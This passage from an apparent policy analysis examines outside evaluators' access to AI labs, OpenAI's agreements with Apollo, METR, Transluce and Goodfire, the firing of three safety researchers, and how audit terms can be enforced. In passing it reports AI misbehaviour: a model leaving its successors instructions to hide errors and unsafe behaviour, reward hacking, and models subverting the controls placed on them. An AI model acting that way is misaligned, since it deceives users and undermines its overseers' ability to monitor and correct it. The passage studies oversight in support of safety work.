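METR concentrates on whether Anthropic could lose control of its models, though, which is a much smaller job than examining the whole company. One METR employee found several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. AI can also do some of the reading, although the Hugging Face investigation showed how unreliable it can be.

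A more important difference than numbers is that bank examiners work for an authority that the bank didn't choose and can't dismiss, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it. METR has the advantage that it can publish, while examiners' reports on particular banks are normally confidential. But if Anthropic ignored METR, it would face a critical report rather than the orders and fines that a bank faces for ignoring its examiner.

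John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, calling the agreement the best news of the week and hoping it would become standard. Krell also thought it was better to have the agreement than not, but regarded six researchers as a pilot and proposed judging Anthropic by whether it admits more as its models become more capable. After its recent fundraising, METR can probably afford to send a larger team if Anthropic allows it.

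## OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators and its dismissal of three researchers

On 12 September 2026, the day Dario Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would also let evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they run. Between the pledge and the announcement, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, including its main technical contact with METR.

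### What Altman promised and what OpenAI offered

The November terms compare well with what OpenAI had allowed a few months earlier. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the results of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Both had an escort on site, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently tell readers about those redactions. Under the new agreements, Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

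But Altman had promised more than an improvement on the summer. OpenAI's announcement, which ITPro quotes, offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, rather than employee-level access. Evaluators therefore have to know what to ask for and then persuade OpenAI to provide it. Zvi points out that they can't read Slack, the company's messaging system. An employee might learn there, without having thought to ask, that a safeguard had been failing for weeks.

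OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which is much harder to meet. Transluce said explicitly that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

### The four agreements

The table is based on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and press accounts of the terms.

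| Evaluator | Main question | Time and staff | Access | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors? | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records, for agreed claims and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | The public, in two reports, though OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | One training run first; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI, which says that reports will follow |
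| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks on site from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | The public, except for results on internal-only models; a board committee gets everything |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models while OpenAI trains them? | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

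Apollo's agreement is the most ambitious and covers subversion, in which a model works against the mechanisms meant to keep it or later models under control. There is reason to worry about this at OpenAI. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

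Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In October, Apollo argued that every safety case about scheming must make four claims. These seem to be the same four, so Apollo probably had a good deal of influence over the scope. Its first report will cover the claim about training, and its second will cover the other three.

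To study training, Apollo will get relevant code and data, records of models' rewards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. It can also send prompts to checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. If a model starts to hide its mistakes, Apollo can compare checkpoints to find roughly when the behaviour began and then check what OpenAI was rewarding at the time, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not do anything similar.

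OpenAI can still withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but intellectual property is a very broad category at a company whose main asset is knowing how to train models, and Apollo may be unable to tell whether a refusal is sincere. Apollo also accepted less than it had said was necessary seven weeks earlier, when a summary on its blog stated that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access".

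Apollo also has a commercial interest. It became a public benefit corporation, a business that commits itself to a public purpose, in 2026, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* advertises Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents. Apollo will therefore be judging OpenAI's ability to detect misbehaviour while offering a tool for the same task. This could bias it towards finding problems, which would help it sell monitoring, or towards staying friendly with a possible customer. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, but this rule covers employees' shares and not the company's own interest in selling Watcher. Apollo should probably say in both reports whether OpenAI is a customer.

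METR had proposed what OpenAI's footnote calls "a broad survey of misalignment", but the agreement covers only one reinforcement learning run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. The choice of run is sensible, because OpenAI traced some of the bad behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident to reinforcement learning. But METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and a study of one run can't establish whether a problem is common across the company. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Zvi quotes, called the details "extremely narrow".

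METR's second assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitoring systems detect dangerous behaviour. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the summer exercise but has agreed to it only "preliminarily". The two sides have not settled its scope, so it does not yet count as access that METR has.

Transluce will study the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training, to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. It can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this is a good rule for anyone who can't get employee-level access, because it gives readers a record of each refusal.

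Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar tendencies in another such model, it could not publish that finding and would have to show the same weakness in the tests on a released model, which might not have those tendencies. The restriction matters less here than it would in Apollo's study, because Transluce is mainly assessing the tests, and a badly designed test often works badly on every model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it directly.

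OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who come on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use "confidentiality" to turn away someone who had embarrassed it before. It would help if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI rejected and on which grounds.

Goodfire does interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. It will use its own software to monitor training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than any of the other three agreements, but a company that helps to fix a model is poorly placed to give the public an independent verdict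 on it.

Zvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Refusing that much money is some evidence that Goodfire wants to remain independent. But Goodfire might expect another offer, and its owners would then have billions of dollars at stake in its relationship with OpenAI. Goodfire should disclose any renewed talks alongside its findings.

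### When Apollo can publish what an employee says

Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that someone had turned off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation before publishing that.

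Apollo can't put this in its report on the engineer's word alone. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation of the information. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can use what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for other evidence, such as a gap in the monitoring records, and publish the finding if that evidence is good enough. If it finds none, it leaves the weekend out of the report. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can separately request redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

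There is a decent case for this rule. Engineers misremember things, and one person on a large team may not know that a colleague switched on a backup monitor. An attestation also commits the company, so OpenAI would look much worse if an attestation turned out to be false than if an employee's remark did. Financial auditors similarly ask a company's managers to confirm important facts in writing, but if the managers refuse, the auditor generally can't give the accounts a clean opinion. Under Apollo's agreement, the only consequence of a refusal is disclosure.

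The rule works worst for facts that nobody wrote down. If a manager discouraged a team from running a test that might have delayed a release, there may be no record of it, and OpenAI has little reason to confirm it. Even where records exist, Apollo can see them only for the agreed models and periods. If an engineer mentioned something from an earlier month, Apollo might be unable to check it because OpenAI had not agreed to open that month's logs. Apollo must also send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

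Apollo could make the right to report refusals more useful by publishing how many attestations it requested and the general subject of each. If OpenAI had confirmed 30 statements about training data and refused all five about monitoring, for example, readers would learn much more from those details than from a sentence saying that OpenAI had declined "an attestation".

### How the terms compare with AEF-1

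Transluce has the clearest commitment to AEF-1 and says it will use the standard to document its working conditions at OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum also counts METR as an early adopter, while Apollo has written its own rules. AEF-1 would not suit Goodfire's agreement well, because the standard is for independent evaluations and Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's terms do fairly well against AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Six weeks is more than the suggested 20 business days, even allowing for the Christmas holidays. Transluce also controls its text and can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

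The ban on results about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with SecureBio's rule against hiding unfavourable findings. OpenAI could reply that the ban isn't aimed at unfavourable findings, because it covers favourable ones too. That reply fits the rule's wording better than its purpose, since readers still don't see the unfavourable findings. Transluce has disclosed the restriction, and that may be enough to comply, as disclosure seems to have been for SecureBio's short test of Astra.

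Apollo's terms also meet much of the standard. Four months is generous compared with most outside tests, and the promise about unfavourable findings is close to SecureBio's rule. The main doubt is the attestation clause. Apollo controls its conclusions, but OpenAI decides whether supporting evidence can appear if Apollo learned it only in conversation. METR's terms are too unsettled for a useful comparison, at least until METR and OpenAI agree on the monitoring assessment.

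### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, urging the company to keep its promise about outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models' reasoning. They also worried that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

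OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter had outlined, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. They also said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

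Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Korbak believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

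Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. In the posts quoted by the press, Wang did not give a separate account of the accusation, but wrote that others had left OpenAI under suspicious circumstances before and that employees who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

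The public has only these competing statements, which don't establish what happened. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, who had received it, or whether it accused all three of the same thing. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts of what OpenAI told them are first-hand, but their views about its motives are inferences. Both sides could be partly right. An employee might share something that a policy forbids while thinking it was part of the job, and a company might enforce that policy more strictly against a persistent critic. An outside review of the evidence could settle some of this.

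Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed with METR about five weeks later, though it gave METR a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Companies had reasons to limit access long before October, and no public evidence connects the narrower scope to the dismissals.

### How fear can weaken a good contract

An evaluator's contract is with the company, but it relies on employees for much of what it needs to know, and the company can fire them. Being unsure what Korbak did wrong is enough to make those employees more careful, even if they don't believe his version. If OpenAI had said that he sent METR a particular kind of file without permission, his former colleagues would know not to send such files. When all they know is that he talked to METR and then lost his job, the safest course is to tell METR as little as possible.

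A frightened engineer can mislead an evaluator without lying. If asked whether a monitor covers all training runs, the engineer could say that the policy requires it to and not mention the three runs where it didn't. The evaluator would have no way to recognise the omission, and its report could truthfully state that OpenAI had granted every interview on the agreed list. The minders that Reuters said the companies were considering would make engineers even more likely to answer this way.

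Apollo's terms could make the problem worse. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can meet, although Apollo can suggest candidates, so OpenAI will know who is talking to Apollo. When Apollo asks for an attestation, it has to give OpenAI some idea of what it wants confirmed. If only two of the selected employees know about the weekend when the monitor was off, OpenAI may easily guess which of them mentioned it. Apollo can reduce this risk by looking for documents first and asking for an attestation only if it finds none, but then the most sensitive requests will be those that depend entirely on what one person said.

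Apollo might even have trouble reporting that employees were afraid. If several employees told Apollo this privately, it would be information based on employee discussions, and OpenAI might have to attest to it. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work may allow it to report the fear anyway, but the two organisations should settle this before it comes up.

Private interviews would help with some of this. If the evaluator chose whom to interview, and picked some employees at random, an invitation wouldn't mark anyone as a likely critic. Without a manager or escort present, employees could mention doubts they couldn't yet prove. Private interviews still wouldn't protect the only employee who knew a particular fact. To use what it heard without naming the source, the evaluator could treat a remark as a lead and look for confirmation in OpenAI's records. It would need access to records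 that OpenAI hadn't selected to support a particular answer.

Employees also need to know that they are allowed to answer evaluators' questions. OpenAI could give staff a written rule that good-faith answers within the agreed scope are authorised disclosures, with examples of what remains off limits. It could do this without discussing the three dismissals, so it could still keep employment matters private. Anthropic has already given its staff similar encouragement to talk to METR.

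A stronger protection would require the Safety and Security Committee to approve any dismissal that involved contact with an evaluator. Managers could still fire someone who sold secrets to a competitor, but they would first have to show the evidence to people outside the management chain. The protections from retaliation in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter are for evaluators, who are often at less risk than the employees who answer their questions. Whistleblower laws may protect some employees, but a worried engineer is unlikely to read them before deciding how much to tell an evaluator.

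### A first step or a retreat

Supporters of the agreements can point to good partners and important questions. Zvi wrote that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, which is a little generous, since OpenAI had signed the White House Accord and California sued the company in the same week, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. But neither the accord nor the lawsuit obliged OpenAI to show Apollo its training records. Calvin criticised METR's scope but considered the projects reasonable and thought they would be good if they led to better ones.

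There are some signs that they might. OpenAI says this is only the first phase, and Transluce's planned follow-up would include more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. That would begin to address Zvi's most serious complaint, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. Different terms are easier to defend than the article suggests, because a study of training needs different records from a study of tests. The objection to OpenAI's control is much stronger, because OpenAI approved the training run that METR will study, the periods that Apollo can examine and the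 employees who may talk to Apollo. An evaluator can report honestly on everything within those limits and still miss the worst problem.

The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Balesni has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support him on this point.

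The agreements are a real improvement on what OpenAI allowed in the summer, but so far they clearly fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI could reasonably say that it needs a trial period before it lets outsiders see nearly everything. That argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had repeated the pledge in November and set a date for meeting it.

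## Who can enforce the terms

Nobody could make OpenAI keep Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators could have refused to start without it, but then they would probably have had no access at all, and four organisations signed agreements for less access. An evaluator that wants to enforce a term usually has to choose between accepting less and risking its access, because the company it would be challenging also decides whether to invite it back.

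### How dependence encourages restraint

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its next project has a reason to go easy on that developer in the current one. It can do this without lying, by dropping a doubtful criticism or accepting a redaction it could have disputed. METR takes no money from AI companies, but has admitted that its need for good relations with them affected its work.

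A hypothetical example shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose an evaluator expects four more engagements with a developer. After a mild report, it has a 10% chance of losing each one, since budgets change and people leave. After a harsh report, the chance is 40%. On average, the evaluator would keep 3.6 engagements after a mild report and 2.4 after a harsh one, so by writing the harsh report it would lose 1.2 engagements, a third of the work it could otherwise expect from this developer.

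The table changes the assumptions. All of the numbers are made up.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected loss from a harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| Four engagements with one developer | 4 × 0.30 | 1.2 out of 3.6 (33%) |
| Eight more with other developers, who don't mind the report | 4 × 0.30 + 8 × 0 | 1.2 out of 10.8 (11%) |
| Eight more with other developers, whose chance of leaving rises from 10% to 15% | 4 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.05 | 1.6 out of 10.8 (15%) |
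| One developer, which has guaranteed two of the four | 2 × 0.30 | 0.6 out of 3.8 (16%) |
| A third party assigns all four and ignores the developer's opinion of the report | 4 × 0 | 0 |

An evaluator with more clients can bear the loss of one more easily, but the loss is just as large. Having more clients also helps less if the other developers hear about the evaluator's report and get nervous, which is likely in an industry with only a handful of leading companies. Guaranteed access helps until it is about to expire, when the evaluator has to think about renewal. Having a third party assign the evaluator removes the developer's influence, but the evaluator may then worry about pleasing the third party.

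The averages also don't show that a developer that falls out with an evaluator will probably cancel all four engagements at once. If so, the harsh report raises the chance of losing all of them from 10% to 40%. The expected loss is still 1.2 engagements, but a small organisation may care much more about the 40% chance of losing all four.

A harsh report can also bring benefits that the sum leaves out. An evaluator with a reputation for candour may find it easier to attract donors and staff, and one caught softening its findings could lose far more than 1.2 engagements. METR has raised a great deal of money while publishing serious criticism of Anthropic. Dependent evaluators can therefore still publish honest reports, but they stand to lose more by doing so than they should.

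### Do voluntary pilots help or hurt?

Some critics worry less about any single report than about people getting used to these arrangements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) argues that evaluation on the companies' terms is becoming normal, and that embedded evaluation could make developers' control over the process look natural. Independent verification organisations are licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. Several American states have passed or proposed laws about them.

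One result is that evaluators get good at answering developers' questions, which are mostly about catastrophic risk, and neglect everyone else's. A hospital or employer needs to know how a model behaves in its own setting, and a test of whether the model could help build a weapon won't show that. This part of the argument depends on which harms seem most important. People who expect AI to escape human control will be happy for evaluators to concentrate on that risk. Several of the authors also work for organisations that promote or carry out evaluations, so they might benefit from a broader mandate. But their point about developers' control over evaluations applies to any topic.

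Supporters of voluntary pilots can reply that legislators are unlikely to require something nobody has tried. The history of the Illinois audit law supports them. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected to requiring private auditors to make "highly subjective" judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, was comfortable keeping the requirement because small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Some of those specialists presumably learned to do it by working with developers that had no duty to give them access.

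Pilots can also set bad precedents. The Illinois law bans fees that depend on an auditor's findings, a practice SecureBio and OpenAI had already rejected. But it also lets developers keep choosing the auditor and redacting the report, so the existing arrangement is now law. Lawmakers may have taken these ideas from financial auditing rather than from METR's agreements.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve and help keep people from mistaking a pilot for the finished product. (Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 measure what an evaluator can see.) At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The paper recommends that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon, which requires auditors to see more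 private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. An AAL-4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The levels could give evaluators some bargaining power, because a developer that refused access would get a lower grade and customers could ask why. The paper recommends that governments require audits from AI companies that sell to them, especially for health and defence, and that insurers state more clearly which AI risks they cover. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a more lenient auditor. An evaluator asking for 20 days is in a much stronger position if every competitor's contract has the same figure.

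### What each means of enforcement can do

The table shows how things stood in early December 2026.

| Means | What it can compel | When | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Damages, or possibly access | Now, though slowly | Whoever signed it |
| Publicity and withdrawal | Nothing directly | Now, if the contract allows disclosure | Any developer that cares about its reputation |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Six companies |
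| EU AI Act and its code of practice | External testing under the code; access and fines under the Act | Fines from August 2026, under the Act as adopted | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| Illinois audit law | A yearly audit, with fines of up to $1 million and then $3 million | From January 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois whistleblower rules | No retaliation for certain reports | From January 2027 | Developers of the most capable models |
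| FRONTIER AI Act | An assessment every six months | Only if Congress passes it | The largest developers |
| Shared industry standards | Nothing, unless a law or contract adopts them | No date | Companies that accept them |

### Contracts, publicity and walking away

The right to sue over a broken contract is of limited use to an evaluator. Suppose a developer promises 20 days of testing and provides 12. A court would normally ask how much money the evaluator lost as a result, and an unpaid evaluator may have lost almost none. The public lost more, but it normally couldn't sue because it didn't sign the contract. A judge could in theory order the developer to provide the missing days, but by then the model would probably have been on sale for months.

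The developer has much better remedies than the evaluator. If an evaluator leaks a trade secret, the developer can point to a large commercial loss, and courts are used to ordering people to keep secrets. So the same document may hardly bind the developer while binding the evaluator quite tightly.

Better drafting could make the terms easier to enforce. The contract could set a sum the developer owes for each missing day, payable to a charity so that the evaluator doesn't profit from a breach. Or it could release the evaluator from confidentiality about the terms as soon as the developer broke one. The second clause is probably more useful, because the evaluator can use it without going to court.

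The main sanction now is publicity. When OpenAI cut short SecureBio's time with Astra, the only known consequence was that SecureBio told people. Among the partnerships described so far, no developer is known to have paid damages, a fine or any other penalty for breaking its terms with an evaluator. A developer could have been penalised in private, because most of these contracts are secret and a settlement could be too, but a secret penalty would do little to deter other companies.

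Publicity works fastest when the developer wants something from the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They are mainly thinking of models that change after an audit. An evaluator could also use this idea to protect its access, by stating that its conclusion holds only while it can inspect the monitoring records. If the developer ended that access, the reassuring conclusion would lapse without the evaluator having to prove a breach of contract.

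An evaluator can also leave partway through. This hurts the developer more if the evaluator announced the work at the start, because people will notice that the evaluator has left.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports.

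The outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This doesn't cover whether the controls are adequate, since even a monitor that checks one conversation in a thousand may be operating as the company intended.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is less firm, since the companies "will aim to" have the committee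 meet by the end of January, according to the White House, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The published dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish and come with no rules about what the auditors may see or publish. OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside evaluators, so they may meet the auditor deadline without doing much new. The promise could matter more at companies that have said less about giving outsiders access. But four weeks is very little time to negotiate good terms, and a company in a hurry may prefer an auditor that asks for few.

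Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) points out that it has no legal weight and only suggests that companies "should" adopt the controls. Trump called it "morally binding". The government can also apply informal pressure, because it buys AI and can create problems for companies that embarrass it. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke their privacy policies. That might help if a developer advertised an audit that never took place, but a vague promise to work with an auditor would be hard to prove false.

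The accord could still lead to laws. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the accord as saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If that happened, it would be a point in favour of voluntary steps. Kalkar and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think the accord risks making independent verification less meaningful, since companies can call an evaluation independent while choosing and paying for it themselves.

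The signatories also agreed to meet to set shared standards and best practices. The December dates cover only each company's internal standards, so there is still no deadline for agreeing on shared standards or creating a permanent body to write them. It matters who writes the shared standards because they could later gain legal force. The Illinois law requires a company's safety framework to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If developers alone wrote that consensus, auditors could be checking them against rules the developers had designed to be easy to meet. Brundage and colleagues would prefer a non-profit that oversees the auditors, sets standards subject to government approval, and can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

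### Illinois from 2028

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit bill. While considering it, legislators moved the start of the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028, so developers have more than a year to prepare. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before then.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty. The Act also doesn't address the auditor's hope of being hired again the next year, which is the pressure in the invented example.

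Under its security rules, the developer can make the auditor read documents on the premises and can restrict the auditor's notes. The auditor's report must cover how well the developer complied, any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the kinds of information the auditor saw. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The developer also sends the state a redacted copy. The Act gives the auditor no right to publish its own version.

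If a developer refused to show the auditor something important, the auditor couldn't sue, because the Act creates no private right of action. Only the Attorney General could sue, and the list of punishable violations doesn't include denying access. The list does include failing to have an independent audit "as required", so the Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the necessary documents doesn't meet the requirement. That argument seems reasonable, but no court will have considered it before 2028.

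The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law starts to apply, and the leading developers earn far more than that threshold. An official finding that a company had broken its safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

The most interesting provision for evaluators concerns safety frameworks rather than audits. From 2028 a large developer must publish a framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and it can be fined for failing to follow it. If Anthropic wrote METR's present terms into its framework, for example, breaking them could violate state law, whereas now only METR could sue over them. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to write something vaguer, such as that they will work with outside experts where appropriate.

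The Act's whistleblower rules start earlier, on 1 January 2027, along with most of its other duties. They protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against these employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

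But this section protects only reports to state or federal authorities, to a manager, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate, so it leaves out reports to an outside evaluator. An engineer who told METR about a broken monitor would get no protection from it, and would have been safer calling the Attorney General's hotline. That gap looks important after OpenAI's dismissals in October. A legislature could close much of it by also protecting reports to evaluators who are working under a written agreement. METR's own staff aren't covered either, because they are not the developer's employees.

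Other states have started by regulating the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations earn official status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to hire them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved organisations, and companies that pass an evaluation get some help with their evidence if they are sued. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if it lost its independence. These measures could discourage lenient evaluators, but they can't make a developer give a good one access.

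### Brussels and Washington

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its Code of Practice requires outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. One is for a model similar to, or safer than, another that has already been through the process. The other is for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept.

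The code also has rules on giving some evaluators free access after release, and these protect publication better than most of the private agreements do. Companies promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for their findings as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Companies also can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The published descriptions of METR's agreement with Anthropic include no such limit.

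Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but the EU's AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not. Signing is meant to help them show that they comply with the Act. Under Article 92 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

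An expert the Commission appoints doesn't need the developer's invitation, so the developer can't retaliate by withholding the next one. This is very close to the last row of the invented example. However, the Commission can appoint an expert only when it lacks the information to judge compliance or is investigating a serious risk, so the power is a backstop rather than a routine audit. An evaluator in a private partnership can't invoke it, though it could tell the Commission that something was wrong if its contract allowed.

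The United States has nothing similar at federal level. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill's status as introduced. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

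The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a rival proposal that is only a discussion draft, would also require assessments twice a year. It would protect the organisations doing them from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That is a stronger safe harbour than any developer has offered, but it would protect careless evaluators too. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. The Illinois Act would let a developer comply through a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits.

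Even a compulsory assessment needs to lead to action. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk. If an evaluator found bad monitoring and a dishonest risk report but no imminent catastrophic risk, its findings might change nothing.

### Separating payment from selection

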